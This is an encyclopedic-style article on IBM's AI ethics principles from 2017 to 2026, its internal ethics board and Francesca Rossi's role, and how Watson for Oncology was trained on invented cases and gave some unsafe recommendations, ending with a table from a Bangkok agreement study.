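# IBM's AI ethics principles in the Watson years: the 2017 Davos statement, the 2018 principles and the AI Ethics Board

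## What did IBM promise in 2017 and 2018, and how did the promises present Watson?

In January 2017 IBM published three principles for its work on artificial intelligence. It issued a revised set in May 2018, gave an internal ethics board its mandate in 2019 and reworded the principles again in 2026. Early in this period IBM also sold AI to hospitals, banks and other businesses under the Watson brand, and its chief executive, Ginni Rometty, presented the principles and Watson at the same events.

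### Watson and IBM's revenue

An IBM research team under David Ferrucci spent several years building Watson to compete on *Jeopardy!*, an American quiz show whose contestants respond to clues in the form of a question. In 2011 Watson beat two of the show's most successful players, Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter. It worked offline from about 200 million stored pages. For each clue, it ran hundreds of language-analysis algorithms in parallel, collected candidate answers, scored the evidence for each, and buzzed in only when its confidence in the best one was high enough. Watson rated an answer as more likely to be right if many algorithms reached it separately.

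The win made Watson famous, and IBM put the name on a growing range of commercial products. In 2013 it announced an early one, for lung cancer treatment decisions at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. Fortune (2015) quoted Rometty calling Watson "our moon shot" and reported that IBM's management was betting the company's future on it, with health care as the first big bet.

IBM had reason to look for new sources of revenue when Rometty announced the principles. Two days later, on 19 January 2017, the company reported its nineteenth consecutive quarter of falling revenue. *IBM Still Hopeful After 19 Consecutive Quarters Of Declining Revenue* (Vanian, 2017) described analysts pressing IBM's finance chief on when newer businesses, including Watson, would make up for the shrinking trade in servers, software licences and consulting. In AIwire's *IBM Reports 2016 Fourth Quarter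 and Full Year Financial Results* (2017), Rometty said the newer businesses now brought in more than 40 percent of revenue and called Watson "the world's leading AI platform for business". Watson's own revenue is harder to determine, because IBM reported it as part of a larger segment, Cognitive Solutions, which earned $5.3 billion of the quarter's $21.8 billion according to The Register's *Big Blue's blues diffuse* (2017).

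### The Davos statement

Rometty spoke on 17 January 2017 at the annual meeting of the World Economic Forum in Davos, Switzerland. Her panel also included Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, Joichi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab, and Ron Gutman, the founder of HealthTap, an online service that connects patients with doctors. The World Economic Forum's *Artificial Intelligence Must Be Designed to Augment Human Ability and Opportunity* (2017) presents the speakers as largely agreeing that technology should extend what people can do and should not replace them. Nadella also asked who is responsible for a decision when no human wrote the algorithm that made it. Ito described a face-recognition system that failed on dark faces, and blamed the lack of diversity among its engineers. IBM's statement of the same day does not cover liability or bias.

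Rometty discussed the principles and Watson together. She expected Watson to touch about a billion people that year, according to TechRepublic's *3 guiding principles for ethical AI, from IBM CEO Ginni Rometty* (2017). Her example of the principles at work was Watson's adviser for cancer doctors, which IBM was then rolling out in India, China, Thailand, Finland and the Netherlands. She said India had one oncologist for every 1,600 patients. "You get this reach when those principles are followed," she said, crediting the principles for Watson's spread before anyone had tested whether the product followed them. SiliconANGLE's *IBM CEO Ginni Rometty lays out guidelines for ethical AI development* (2017) reported that she also told the audience people could always "pull the plug" on such systems.

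The written version is IBM's *Transparency and Trust in the Cognitive Era*. At the time, IBM preferred to call AI "cognitive computing", and the "cognitive era" was the period it said AI was starting. The statement has three headings.

Under *purpose*, IBM said that its AI exists to augment human intelligence, and that the systems businesses and society build it into will and should stay under human control. Under *transparency*, it promised to "make clear" several things about its products, and said that clients own their business models and intellectual property. Under *skills*, it said it would work to help students, workers and citizens learn to use cognitive systems and do the new jobs these systems would create.

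Most of this is aspiration. No one could show that IBM had failed to "work to help" people gain skills, since the statement sets no number of people and no date. The pledge to augment human intelligence is nearly as loose, because almost any software that a person uses can count as augmenting that person. Three of the transparency promises are different. IBM undertook to disclose:

- when, and for what purposes, it applies AI in the products it develops and deploys;
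- the major sources of data and expertise behind their output;
- the methods it used to train them.

An outsider can check whether these disclosures can be found for any given Watson product. But IBM did not say who would receive them, where it would publish them, or who would check them. Briefing a hospital's purchasing department might satisfy the wording, even if patients were told nothing.

IBM had published a longer list of recommendations in September 2016, four months before the Davos statement. *Learning to trust artificial intelligence systems*, by Banavar, its chief science officer for cognitive computing, said that AI systems should be able to explain, in terms people understand, how they interpreted an input and why they recommended a particular output. Developers should manage bias, which can enter through the training data or the algorithm. They should also verify, validate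 and test every system before deployment, and run field tests for ethical problems before a wide release. The paper also announced an internal ethics board. None of these items is in the Davos statement, so a buyer who relied on that text alone had IBM's assurance about where Watson's training came from, but no assurance that its advice was accurate or that anyone could explain it.

### "Augmented" and "cognitive"

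IBM chose its vocabulary partly to reassure the public, and Banavar was open about this. He wrote that the biggest obstacle to calming public anxiety about AI was perhaps "semantic". He argued that the phrase "artificial intelligence" suggests machines that replicate human thought, and so sets people against machines. IBM therefore preferred "augmented intelligence" or "cognitive computing" for systems that support human judgment. At Davos, Rometty said, "We say cognitive, not AI, because we are augmenting intelligence."

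The word "augmented" describes Watson's medical and business products reasonably well, since they gave recommendations and a person decided what to do with them. But it describes how a customer uses a system, and the customer can change that. Companies can use the same question-answering software to assist call-centre workers or to replace them.

IBM opened the 2017 statement by describing Watson as a cognitive system that can "reason" over data, form hypotheses and judgments, and learn from its own experience. It said such systems differ from ordinary programmed computers as much as those computers differed from the punched-card tabulators before them. A few lines later, IBM wrote, "Cognitive systems will not realistically attain consciousness or independent agency." Together, the passages present Watson as clever enough to be worth buying and incapable of ever becoming a threat. These claims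 do not strictly contradict each other, since a system can form a judgment without acting on it, but the combination was convenient for a company selling Watson.

The sentence on consciousness and agency also goes further than Banavar had. He treated artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a very distant goal, and said scientific understanding of it was at an extremely early stage. His definition was demanding: an autonomous, self-aware system with all human abilities, including consciousness. Banavar was describing how little anyone knew in 2016, but the Davos statement made a forecast with no end date. It said that IBM's position rested on science as well as principle, but cited no science. It also treated consciousness and agency together, although a program might pursue goals over many steps without feeling anything. The denial of agency was accurate for Watson in 2017 but a guess about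 future cognitive systems in general, and by 2026 IBM was itself selling software for building AI agents.

Other groups were writing about the same worries at the time. On 28 September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google with its AI unit DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI, a non-profit meant to improve public understanding of AI and develop best practices. They announced it at Watson's headquarters in New York. TelecomTV's *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (2016) reports that the companies promised equal numbers of corporate and outside board members and said that the partnership did not intend to lobby governments. IBM's representative among the founders was Francesca Rossi, a researcher on AI ethics. Her statement in the joint announcement used IBM's own term, referring to "AI and cognitive computing technologies".

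Parloff (2016), in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, judged that the venture aimed at least partly to defuse public fear. He sorted the fears into rational ones, chiefly about jobs, and premature ones about robots taking over. In its 2017 statement, IBM addressed the worry about jobs with the word "augment" and the skills pledge, and the worry about robots with the sentence on consciousness. SiliconANGLE reported Rometty's remarks as relief from predictions that a superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity.

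A conference at Asilomar, in California, produced a very different text. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on large-scale risks from technology, had gathered academics and people from industry there to see what they could agree on. It published its account, *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), on 18 January, the day after Rometty's panel. One of the 23 principles in the institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), that humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI, is consistent with IBM's own statement. In the nineteenth, however, the institute notes the lack of consensus among experts and advises everyone to "avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". IBM had made such an assumption the day before. Later principles call for planning against catastrophic risks and for strict controls on systems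 that improve themselves.

IBM's researchers knew this debate well. Both Rossi and Banavar appear on the Future of Life Institute's list of experts who gave interviews on the Asilomar principles. Ignorance therefore hardly explains the confident sentence in the Davos statement. IBM was telling hospitals to trust Watson, so it had little to gain from saying that nobody knew how far the technology would advance.

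### The principles of May 2018

By early 2018 the public argument had moved from robots to data. Rometty's article for that year's Davos meeting, *We need a new era of data responsibility*, is mostly about data, and cites the mass breaches and the manipulation of online platforms that had drawn worldwide attention in 2017. It also contains her strictest statement on AI, which goes further than any version of IBM's principles: companies must explain why their algorithms make the decisions they do, and if they cannot, "their products shouldn't be on the market".

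IBM made its new Principles for Trust and Transparency public on 24 May 2018, when Rometty gave a keynote at the VivaTech conference in Paris. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect the next day. Axios' *IBM bringing 1,800 AI jobs to France* (2018) had already reported that she would make a new commitment on data privacy and criticise technology companies that failed to protect their customers' data. The organisers' press release, Viva Technology's *Ginni Rometty, Chairman, President and CEO of IBM* (2018), advertised a talk on both Watson's impact and the principles. VentureBeat's *IBM CEO Ginni Rometty calls on developers to embrace responsible AI principles* (2018) reported that Rometty joked on stage that a coming age of exponential learning might one day be called "Watson's Law", and that she told the audience Watson's design followed the principles.

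IBM has since edited its web page of the principles, so the early wording needs checking. A leaflet that IBM issued while Rometty was still chief executive has the same three headlines as the fuller web text that quotes her, and nearly the same sentences on augmentation, ownership, explainability and bias. A later version of the page adds watsonx, IBM's newer AI platform, and drops the quotation but keeps the commitments. The table compares the 2017 and 2018 texts with the 2026 wording. In 2026 IBM also had a second tier of "pillars" beneath the principles, which are the properties it wants in an AI system.

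| Subject | January 2017 | May 2018 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Augment human intelligence | Augment, "not replace", human intelligence | Augment human capabilities, through technology of any kind |
| Data | Clients own their business models and intellectual property | Data and insights belong to their creator | "Responsible data governance" |
| Openness | Disclose uses of AI, main sources and training methods | The same disclosures, and technology must be "transparent and explainable" | Technology should be "open and transparent"; explanations come under a pillar |
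| Bias | Absent | IBM tests for it continually | Fairness, as a pillar |
| Skills | A principle of its own | Part of purpose | Outside the principles |
| Consciousness and agency | Systems will not realistically attain either | Absent | Absent |

The 2018 principles benefited IBM's customers most. IBM promised that clients own their data and the insights its AI draws from it, and that it would use client data only with the client's agreement and for purposes specified in the contract. These are firm commitments that a client can enforce through the contract. The word "creator" in the headline is less exact. VentureBeat took it to mean the person who created the data, but in IBM's text the owner is the client. When a hospital loads patient records into Watson, the principle protects the hospital from IBM but gives the patients no ownership.

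The ownership principle also suited IBM's place in the market, because IBM sold to businesses and the companies in trouble over personal data in 2018 were consumer platforms. Fortune's *A ‘Trust Crisis’* (2018) reports that Rometty, speaking in Brussels that November, blamed a few dominant consumer platforms for a collapse of trust and urged governments to aim regulation at them. IBM wanted lighter regulation of AI itself. IBM's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a slide deck for a talk on public policy, lists the three principles as purpose, ownership and explainability, and a few slides later warns that over-regulating AI "freezes innovation".

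In 2018, IBM added that new technology "must" be explainable, at least where AI helps to make important decisions. But the list of things that IBM itself will make clear repeats the 2017 disclosures almost word for word. On explanations, IBM offers only "firm support" for policies that would ensure people understand how a system came to its conclusion. The detailed text does not guarantee that Watson would explain each recommendation, though a reader could easily take the headline to mean that.

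IBM was more candid about bias. It said that no one can ever fully eliminate bias, and that it continually tests its systems and looks for new data sets to correct them. It did not promise to publish the results, so outsiders could confirm the testing only where IBM chose to show it.

The 2017 statement had a separate heading for skills, under which IBM pledged to help workers. The 2018 principles dropped that heading. Their passage on skills still mentions IBM's investment in training, but in much of it IBM advises governments to align education with the skills employers want, support companies that retrain their staff, and not treat a tax on automation as a substitute.

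In 2018, IBM dropped the sentence on consciousness and independent agency, along with the statement that AI "will and should remain within human control". It gave no reason in the 2018 text for either cut. Perhaps IBM no longer wanted to defend the forecast about consciousness, or perhaps it now saw more need to reassure people about data than about robots. Removing the forecast made the principles more accurate, but removing the statement on human control was a loss. "Augment, not replace" is about people's jobs and abilities, and a system can leave everyone employed and still act without supervision.

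IBM also changed its account of how old the principles were. In January 2017 it wrote that it was establishing them "today". Sixteen months later, according to ChannelWeb's *'Watson's Law' will rival Moore's Law, claims Ginni Rometty in AI keynote*, Rometty called the new set "principles we've lived by for decades" and said IBM was merely making them public. This is believable for client data, because IBM had long stored and processed other companies' records, but hard to believe for explainable AI, because Watson had been on the market for only about five years. IBM made a more careful claim in the letter introducing its corporate responsibility report for 2017, where it described turning "decades of experience into a formal set of guidelines".

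In a November 2024 report on the fifth anniversary of its ethics board, IBM (2024) left the Davos statement out of its list of milestones in AI ethics. The milestones were the appointment of a global leader for AI ethics in 2015, the Partnership on AI in 2016, the Principles for Trust and Transparency in 2018, an internal design playbook in 2021 and an industry alliance in 2023. The likeliest reason for the omission is that the 2018 principles had replaced the 2017 ones. Still, a reader of the list would date IBM's principles to 2018, when the company published the version without the forecast about agency.

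### The 2026 rewording

The headlines of the 2018 principles lasted about eight years. *What is AI ethics?* (Clark and Kosinski, 2021), an explainer that IBM updated on 20 April 2026, still gave all three in their old form. By 22 June 2026, IBM's page on responsible technology had new ones. The change therefore probably became public between those dates, though large companies rarely update all their pages at once and IBM may have settled the wording earlier.

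The principles now cover technology in general, including quantum computing, rather than AI in particular. Two of the changes affect what IBM had promised. One replaces the rule that data and insights belong to their creator with a call for "responsible data governance", meaning the responsible collection, sharing and use of data. It is much harder to say what would violate this principle than what would violate the ownership rule. The new principle is broader in one respect, because the old one dealt with clients' data and offered little to people whose writing or images end up in a training set without their ever having dealt with IBM. The change does not alter existing contracts, and clients may well keep every right they had, but the principles no longer include a plain public statement that the data is theirs.

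The second change concerns explanations. "Transparent and explainable" became "open and transparent", where "open" means open to outside feedback and collaboration. Explainability had been part of the headline principle and also one of five pillars. Under that pillar, IBM had written that any AI system on the market whose recommendations could seriously affect individuals should be able to explain how and why it reached a particular conclusion. In 2026 there are four pillars, and explanations come under transparency, where IBM asks developers to design AI systems to provide "explanations and sufficient observability". IBM no longer ties explanations to decisions that seriously affect individuals, and "must" has become "should".

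IBM did not make the change everywhere. *What is responsible AI?* (Stryker, 2024), an IBM explainer since revised to include the new principles and the four pillars, still contains the 2018 sentence that AI "must be explainable" if it is to help make important decisions.

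## How does the ethics board work, and what has Francesca Rossi done?

In its 2017 statement, IBM did not say who would check that it kept its promises. It eventually gave that job to an internal board, which Francesca Rossi has co-chaired since 2019. IBM built up the board in stages, and at first its members could discuss a product but had little power to stop one.

### From advising to deciding

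Published accounts date the board to 2016, 2018 or 2019. The earliest date marks a promise in the September 2016 paper, where Banavar listed an internal "Cognitive Ethics Board" among IBM's commitments. Its job would be "to discuss, advise and guide" the ethical development of AI. Green and Lim (2021) write in *3 lessons from IBM on designing responsible, ethical AI* that Rossi joined IBM in 2015 to work on AI ethics and convened 40 colleagues, who researched and published the paper.

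In an interview with ACM (2024), a professional society for computing, Rossi said IBM turned her discussion group into a first version of the board. It defined the company's principles and some outside partnerships but was "mostly a coordination, and discussion board". She said IBM made it a decision-making body a few years later. If she meant the principles of May 2018, the first version existed by then, which would explain why Euronews' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021), a Reuters report, dates IBM's ethics committee to 2018. IBM writes that the board "received its mandate in 2019".

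Most likely, a single body grew and gained the power to decide in 2019. No source gives an exact date for the restructuring, but the board had that power by early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when it turned down a client. Later accounts can make the change look planned from the start. Ganapini (2021), in *Responsible Use of Technology*, summarises a case study of IBM in which the 2016 commitment reads "discuss, advise and guide (eventually govern)", but the words in brackets are not in the 2016 paper.

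When Rometty praised Watson's cancer adviser at Davos in January 2017, IBM had at most a committee that could discuss the product.

Rossi thought the slow start was reasonable. She said on the Carnegie Council podcast *Can You Code Gut Feeling?* (2022) that people first needed to learn what AI ethics was and what it had to do with their own work. Divisions used the same words to mean different things, so one of the first jobs was to write a glossary. IBM then restructured the board so it could make decisions and have them adopted.

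### One project under review

Suppose an IBM team wants to sell an employer a system that ranks job applicants. The team first talks to its business unit's focal point, an employee whom IBM has trained in AI ethics. In its 2024 retrospective, IBM says the ethics assessment covers the type of data behind the technology, where it will run, who will use it, and whether someone could later use it for an unintended harmful purpose. For the ranking system, the focal point might ask whose hiring records IBM trained it on, whether recruiters or managers would see the scores, and whether the employer could reuse the scores to decide whom to fire.

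*What should an AI ethics governance framework look like?* (Reed, 2024) describes more of the checklist, drawing on a case study by the research firm Gartner. The focal point also checks privacy law and industry rules, compares the project with the five properties IBM wants in an AI system (fairness, transparency, explainability, robustness and privacy), and looks up similar cases the board has already reviewed. The guidance includes a list of uses that always need the board's approval.

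If the risk is low, the focal point can settle the matter, usually by agreeing on guardrails with the team. A riskier project gets a formal risk assessment and goes to the board. Rossi told Carnegie Council that the board can then approve the project as it stands, approve it with restrictions on use that IBM writes into the client's contract, or refuse it. It can refuse because the technology is not good enough, the use is wrong, or the client's values do not fit IBM's. The employer in this example might get the ranking system on condition that a recruiter reads every application the system ranks low.

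The Policy Advisory Committee is a group of IBM's most senior leaders. According to IBM, it oversees the board and helps set the company's strategy and tolerance for risk. IBM does not explain whether the committee can overturn a refusal by the board, which would matter if a large contract were at stake. A project office helps set the board's agenda, and a network of volunteers promotes the principles among their colleagues.

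This arrangement is practical because IBM had more than 345,000 employees in 2021, and a single board could not read every proposal. But the focal point works in the business unit that hopes to make the sale, and if that person wrongly judges a project harmless, the board may never see it. The list of uses that require approval limits this risk, though IBM's public descriptions of the process do not include the list.

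The descriptions also differ on how a review begins. Rossi said in 2022 that a team "has to talk to" the focal point. In Reed's version, the focal point starts an assessment if someone has identified an ethical issue, so a project might not be assessed if nobody identified one.

### The members

The board's members come from every division, including research, products, marketing and legal. Rossi said IBM chose the top people in each so that they could carry out the board's decisions in their own divisions. The board had about 20 members in 2021, according to Euronews. The members IBM named in November 2024 include its chief sustainability officer, its head of corporate social responsibility, the research fellow Kush Varshney, and Ritika Gunnar, who managed IBM's data and AI software products.

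The members' seniority makes the board's decisions easier to enforce, but also means that people responsible for selling AI help judge whether IBM should sell it. None of IBM's descriptions of the board includes a rule that members step aside when it considers a project from their own division.

Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, became co-chair with Rossi in 2019 and still held the post in November 2024. Tapestry Networks' *Christina Montgomery* lists her earlier IBM jobs as managing attorney, cybersecurity counsel and secretary to the board of directors. Her presence reflects how IBM built the system, by expanding its existing privacy programme to cover AI and reusing many of the same procedures.

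Montgomery also argued IBM's case in public, testifying on 16 May 2023 before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee in favour of "precision regulation", IBM's term for regulating the risks of AI rather than its algorithms. IBM's chief executive has since set out the same approach in more detail, asking that the law hold those who build and deploy AI accountable but not require a licence to develop it. The board takes part in this work, and one member, Roslyn Docktor, credits it with educating lawmakers. The board therefore both checks IBM's products and promotes the company's policy, and a public refusal that helped with the first role could embarrass it in the second.

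The structure described in the 2024 retrospective is entirely internal. Rossi told Carnegie Council that IBM decided against an external advisory board on AI ethics because it preferred working with many outside organisations to taking advice from a few fixed people. These organisations may well bring in a wider range of opinion, but they do not see the deals awaiting approval or vote on them. Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, a campaign group, told Reuters that company ethics committees would be valuable if they became transparent and independent, but he did not think this was realistic and favoured external oversight.

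### Known decisions

Only one refusal is public in any detail. Early in the pandemic, a client asked IBM to customise facial recognition to spot fevers and face coverings. Montgomery told Reuters, in a report carried by Euronews, that the board declined. It concluded that manual checks would be enough and would intrude less on privacy, because nobody would keep the photographs for an AI database. Some months later, IBM announced that it was ending its face-recognition service.

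This is good evidence that the board could turn away business, and the reasoning is specific. But it rests on a co-chair's account, and IBM did not name the client or describe the vote. Google told Reuters more about a comparable case. In October 2020, a committee of about 20 people at its cloud unit voted unanimously against building a credit-scoring system for a financial company, then ruled out all such deals until it could resolve its concerns about bias. Outsiders can watch whether Google keeps to that rule, while Montgomery described only a single decision and no general rule.

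Other evidence is thinner. Rossi said in 2022 that the board had refused some projects, but gave no examples. Jon Lester, a vice president for human-resources technology, presented proposals to the board several times before he joined it in 2024. His comments for IBM confirm that the board reviews AI for the company's own staff as well as for clients. He called its advice critical to following the principles, but did not mention any proposal it had changed. *How to Avoid Ethical Red Flags in Your AI Projects* (Currier, 2025) quotes Rossi as saying that an internal review "may lead to modifications", which does not show how many projects the board has changed.

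There appears to be no public count of the projects the board has reviewed, altered or refused, and no sign of an outside member or auditor. IBM does publish other figures in its 2024 retrospective, reporting that it had trained more than 600 suppliers in technology ethics by the end of 2023 and that its catalogue of AI risks has more than 60 entries. Client confidentiality is a fair reason to withhold names, but it does not explain the lack of totals. IBM (2023) also wrote that the results of the board's reviews are available to all employees, so the information is already shared widely inside the company.

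The board's publications are easier to find. It wrote a paper on the risks of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind generative AI, and IBM built the risk catalogue from it. The catalogue is free to use, and IBM also includes it in watsonx.governance, a product it sells to companies for managing their own AI. Another board paper proposes performance indicators for the loosely worded principle that AI should augment human intelligence.

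### Rossi's route to ethics

Rossi spent most of her career on technical problems. She was a professor of computer science at the University of Padua in Italy, and her research dealt with constraints and preferences. A constraint is a condition that every acceptable solution must meet. In a school timetable, for example, no teacher can be in two rooms at once. Preferences rank the solutions that remain. She also studied how to combine many people's preferences into a group decision, and has published more than 200 articles, according to her biography at the Partnership on AI.

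A year at Harvard University's Radcliffe Institute changed Rossi's direction. The institute brings together about 50 fellows a year from the sciences, arts and humanities, and she was the only computer scientist among them. She told Carnegie Council that the other fellows did not care about her latest theorem and asked what AI would do to society. During that year she also joined an advisory board at the Future of Life Institute, which later organised the Asilomar conference. According to IBM's profile, *Francesca Rossi*, she had taken leave from a tenured post in Padua. She joined IBM in 2015 because she thought a company would let her influence how people used AI in practice while continuing her research.

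Her research at IBM still draws on her earlier subject. The 2016 paper recommended giving machines values by combining fixed rules with what the machines learn from watching people, and Rossi made a similar argument six years later. She said that rules alone are brittle and incomplete, and that learning only from data can miss rules so obvious that they never appear in it.

Her largest project in 2022 was an AI system based on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, careful thinking. The system has fast solvers that answer from past experience, slow solvers that reason through a problem, and a component that chooses between them. In early experiments in a simplified setting, it used mostly the slow solvers at first and shifted to the fast ones as it gained experience, much as people do when they learn a skill. Rossi hopes such machines will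 one day warn people who are trusting their intuition when they shouldn't.

Rossi has been more candid about explainability than IBM was in its principles. In February 2022, almost four years after IBM wrote that new technology must be explainable, she called explainability "still ongoing work". She argued that a system needs some notion of cause and effect to explain its recommendations, and that the most successful machine-learning methods make this difficult. Partial solutions existed, such as pointing to similar past inputs, but users could easily mistake a correlation for a cause. A doctor, a nurse and a patient would also each need a different explanation. If she was right, IBM had set a requirement in 2018 that nobody yet knew how to meet fully for many kinds of AI.

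### Her outside posts and her view of "ethical AI"

Rossi sat on the board of the Partnership on AI and was one of the 52 members of the European Commission's expert group on AI, which worked from 2018 to 2020. She recalled that fewer than ten of them were AI experts and that at the first meeting they had "52 ideas of what AI was", so they had to publish a definition before writing anything else. Their ethics guidelines set seven requirements for "trustworthy AI". The Commission later drew on the guidelines for its proposed AI law, but the law's levels of risk were the Commission's own addition. Rossi stresses that the group worked independently of the Commission, but she and some other members worked for companies that the law would cover, so the group was not independent of industry.

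From 2022 to 2024, Rossi was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), an international society of AI researchers. The society asks people who submit papers to its conference to discuss the possible ethical implications of their work. She supported this practice and wanted to take it further.

Rossi avoids the phrase "ethical AI". "Technology is not ethical or unethical, it's the whole ecosystem around it," she told Baram (2021), in *How IBM is preparing for a new era of A.I. ethics*. Her "ecosystem" includes everyone from researchers and developers to policymakers and consumers. Her view has merit because the same face-recognition software can unlock a phone or track a protester, so the board has reason to review each use as well as the software. The view also suits IBM's lobbying for laws that do not regulate algorithms.

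Taken literally, though, her view is too simple, because a hiring system that has learned from biased records will treat applicants unfairly whoever runs it. Rossi recognizes this. She told ACM that most problems come either from the limits of the technology or from how people decide to use it, and bad technology is one of her reasons for refusing a project. Her view works better as a claim about responsibility, since people chose the records and decided to sell the system.

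### The Responsible Technology Board

By June 2026 IBM had renamed the ethics board the Responsible Technology Board, and Betsy Greytok had replaced Montgomery as co-chair. According to IBM, it now covers AI and "emerging technologies like quantum computing". In 2021 the board was already discussing implants and wearable devices that connect brains to computers, and whether hackers might use them to manipulate thoughts. Its 2024 mission also mentioned "other technologies" in brackets.

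IBM has not explained why it dropped the word "ethics". It may have wanted a name that fitted quantum computing, though the new name also avoids the phrase Rossi dislikes. The board's 2024 mission was to provide "governance and decision-making", while the 2026 mission refers to governance, standards and the practical application of principles. The new wording probably does not mean the board has gone back to giving advice, because IBM still describes it elsewhere as overseeing decision-making.

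Greytok and Rossi compare governance to the brakes on a car, which "give us the ability to drive faster". The benefit is real, since teams can move quickly on low-risk projects once a focal point has cleared them. The comparison places less emphasis on governance as a way to stop projects, and IBM has published little about how often the board does so.

Rossi's title has changed along with the board's name. In 2024 she was IBM's AI Ethics Global Leader. *Francesca Rossi*, SNF Nostos' speaker page for a 2026 event, lists her as IBM's Global Leader for Responsible AI and AI Governance.

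## Did Watson and IBM's other AI work keep the promises?

Transparency is the easiest of IBM's promises to check, because outsiders later learned in some detail who trained Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for advising cancer doctors, and on what data.

### How doctors trained Watson for Oncology

In September 2017 the health news outlet STAT published an investigation of the product, which Scientific American also ran as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. STAT's reporters sat in on a training session in New York, where five IBM engineers and three oncologists from Memorial Sloan Kettering discussed bladder cancer that had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The question was whether Watson should recommend removing the bladder, and the surgeon said the operation seldom cured such patients.

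For each scenario, the doctors had to sort the treatments into green (recommended), orange (an alternative) and red (not recommended). Marisa Kollmeier, the radiation oncologist, pointed out that they did not have a trial to support every choice, but they sorted the treatments anyway.

When a doctor elsewhere entered a patient's details, Watson returned the treatment that the New York doctors preferred for that kind of patient. It also searched the medical literature and displayed relevant studies, but did not base its recommendation on them. The reporters wrote that later sessions on bladder cancer would add the records of real patients. Even then, the training would cover which treatment the doctors favoured but not which patients lived longer.

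Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea, found that Watson sometimes recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy drug, for patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes. To support the recommendation, it displayed a study of patients whose cancer had spread there. Kang could not find out why Watson had chosen the drug. Watson clearly failed the standard IBM announced the following year, in 2018, that new technology must be explainable.

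The trainers were open about their influence. Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, called it "a very unapologetic bias" and argued that doctors who rarely see a given cancer would benefit from the views of people who see it constantly. That is a good reason to buy the product if the buyer knows whose views it reflects.

### What IBM disclosed

IBM kept part of its promise. Its press releases named Memorial Sloan Kettering as Watson's only trainer, so any hospital could learn which institution's training the advice was based on.

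Some customers still misunderstood where Watson's advice came from. A medical director at Jupiter Medical Center in Florida told patients that Watson gave them "a worldwide consultation". The chief executive of Hackensack Meridian Health in New Jersey believed it drew on how doctors around the world treated colon cancer. Deborah DiSanzo, who ran IBM's Watson Health division, added to the confusion when she told the reporters that the sheer amount of data removed any bias. IBM later said she had meant Watson in general.

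The more serious gap concerned the patients in Watson's training data. In July 2018, STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* described two presentations that Andrew Norden, Watson Health's deputy chief health officer, had given in June and July 2017. Norden reported that the training cases were "synthetic", meaning that doctors had made up the patients. One or two doctors supplied the recommendations for each type of cancer. The number of cases for each of eight cancers ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer, and nobody had consulted a statistician about how many were needed.

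IBM told the public something different. In February 2017, it said on its website that Watson compared patients with "thousands of historical cases". In the spring of 2018, John Kelly, the senior vice president responsible for Watson, said the system had taken in all of Memorial Sloan Kettering's data, including "historic patients and results".

Memorial Sloan Kettering said that it first used historical cases, in 2014, and that IBM then decided invented ones worked better. Standards of care change quickly, so a system trained on old records can learn outdated treatments, and invented cases can cover options that the hospital's own patients never received. Jonathan Chen of Stanford University thought invented cases might work if someone showed that they resembled real ones. These are reasonable arguments for the method, but they don't explain why IBM's executives went on describing real patients.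 Kelly may have been thinking of the 2014 training, but his listeners could not have guessed that.

IBM's own leaders had set a standard of transparency. In September 2017, weeks after Norden's second presentation, Rometty said of training data, "You must be transparent about it because that matters in these decisions." According to CIO Australia's *Unexplainable algos?*, she repeated the point in January 2018 and applied it to the trainers as well as the data. IBM met this standard when it named the hospital that trained Watson for Oncology, but it was not transparent about the training data.

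IBM told STAT that it had continuously improved the product, that its 11 software releases in the previous year included national treatment guidelines for some cancers, and that 230 hospitals were using it. Its reply did not address the invented patients.

### The patient with severe bleeding

Norden also reported that IBM's medical specialists and its customers had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". In one example, Watson recommended combination chemotherapy and bevacizumab, a drug that blocks the growth of the blood vessels feeding a tumour, for a 65-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer and signs of severe bleeding. In the United States, bevacizumab carried a boxed warning of severe or fatal haemorrhage, and doctors were not supposed to give it to patients who were already bleeding seriously.

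The same combination could be a sensible choice for a different patient. The mistake was not ruling out the drug for this man, since a doctor would treat his bleeding as a decisive reason against it.

Memorial Sloan Kettering, rather than IBM, responded about this case, saying it believed that the recommendation came up while IBM was testing the system and that no real patient received it. The documents do not mention harm to any patient, and testing is meant to find errors like this. But IBM was already selling the product around the world when Norden presented the example, and some complaints came from hospitals that had bought it. A doctor at Jupiter told IBM that the hospital could not use Watson for most cases.

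Norden was just as blunt about IBM's research. Most studies of Watson for Oncology measured concordance, the share of cases in which Watson and the doctors chose the same treatment. He wrote that IBM's studies had been "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely", and warned that a rigorous study could be embarrassing or seriously damage the business. In the 2017 investigation, however, he rejected the idea that IBM should have run a clinical trial before selling Watson, asking whether anyone had ever run a randomised trial of parachutes.

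### How often doctors accepted the advice

The best designed of the agreement studies in this record came later, from Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok. *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021) covered patients treated there for breast, colon, lung or rectal cancer between January 2017 and July 2018. It paired each treatment a patient had received with one that Watson recommended. If the two differed, a panel of the hospital's cancer specialists judged them without knowing which was which. This masking matters because doctors who know that a suggestion comes from a machine may rate it higher or lower.

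| Result | Treatment pairs |
| --- | --- |
| Identical treatments | 166 |
| Different, equally acceptable | 21 |
| Both acceptable, Watson's preferred | 18 |
| Both acceptable, clinicians' preferred | 14 |
| Only Watson's unacceptable | 47 |
| Only the clinicians' unacceptable | 19 |
| Both unacceptable | 28 |
| Total | 313 |

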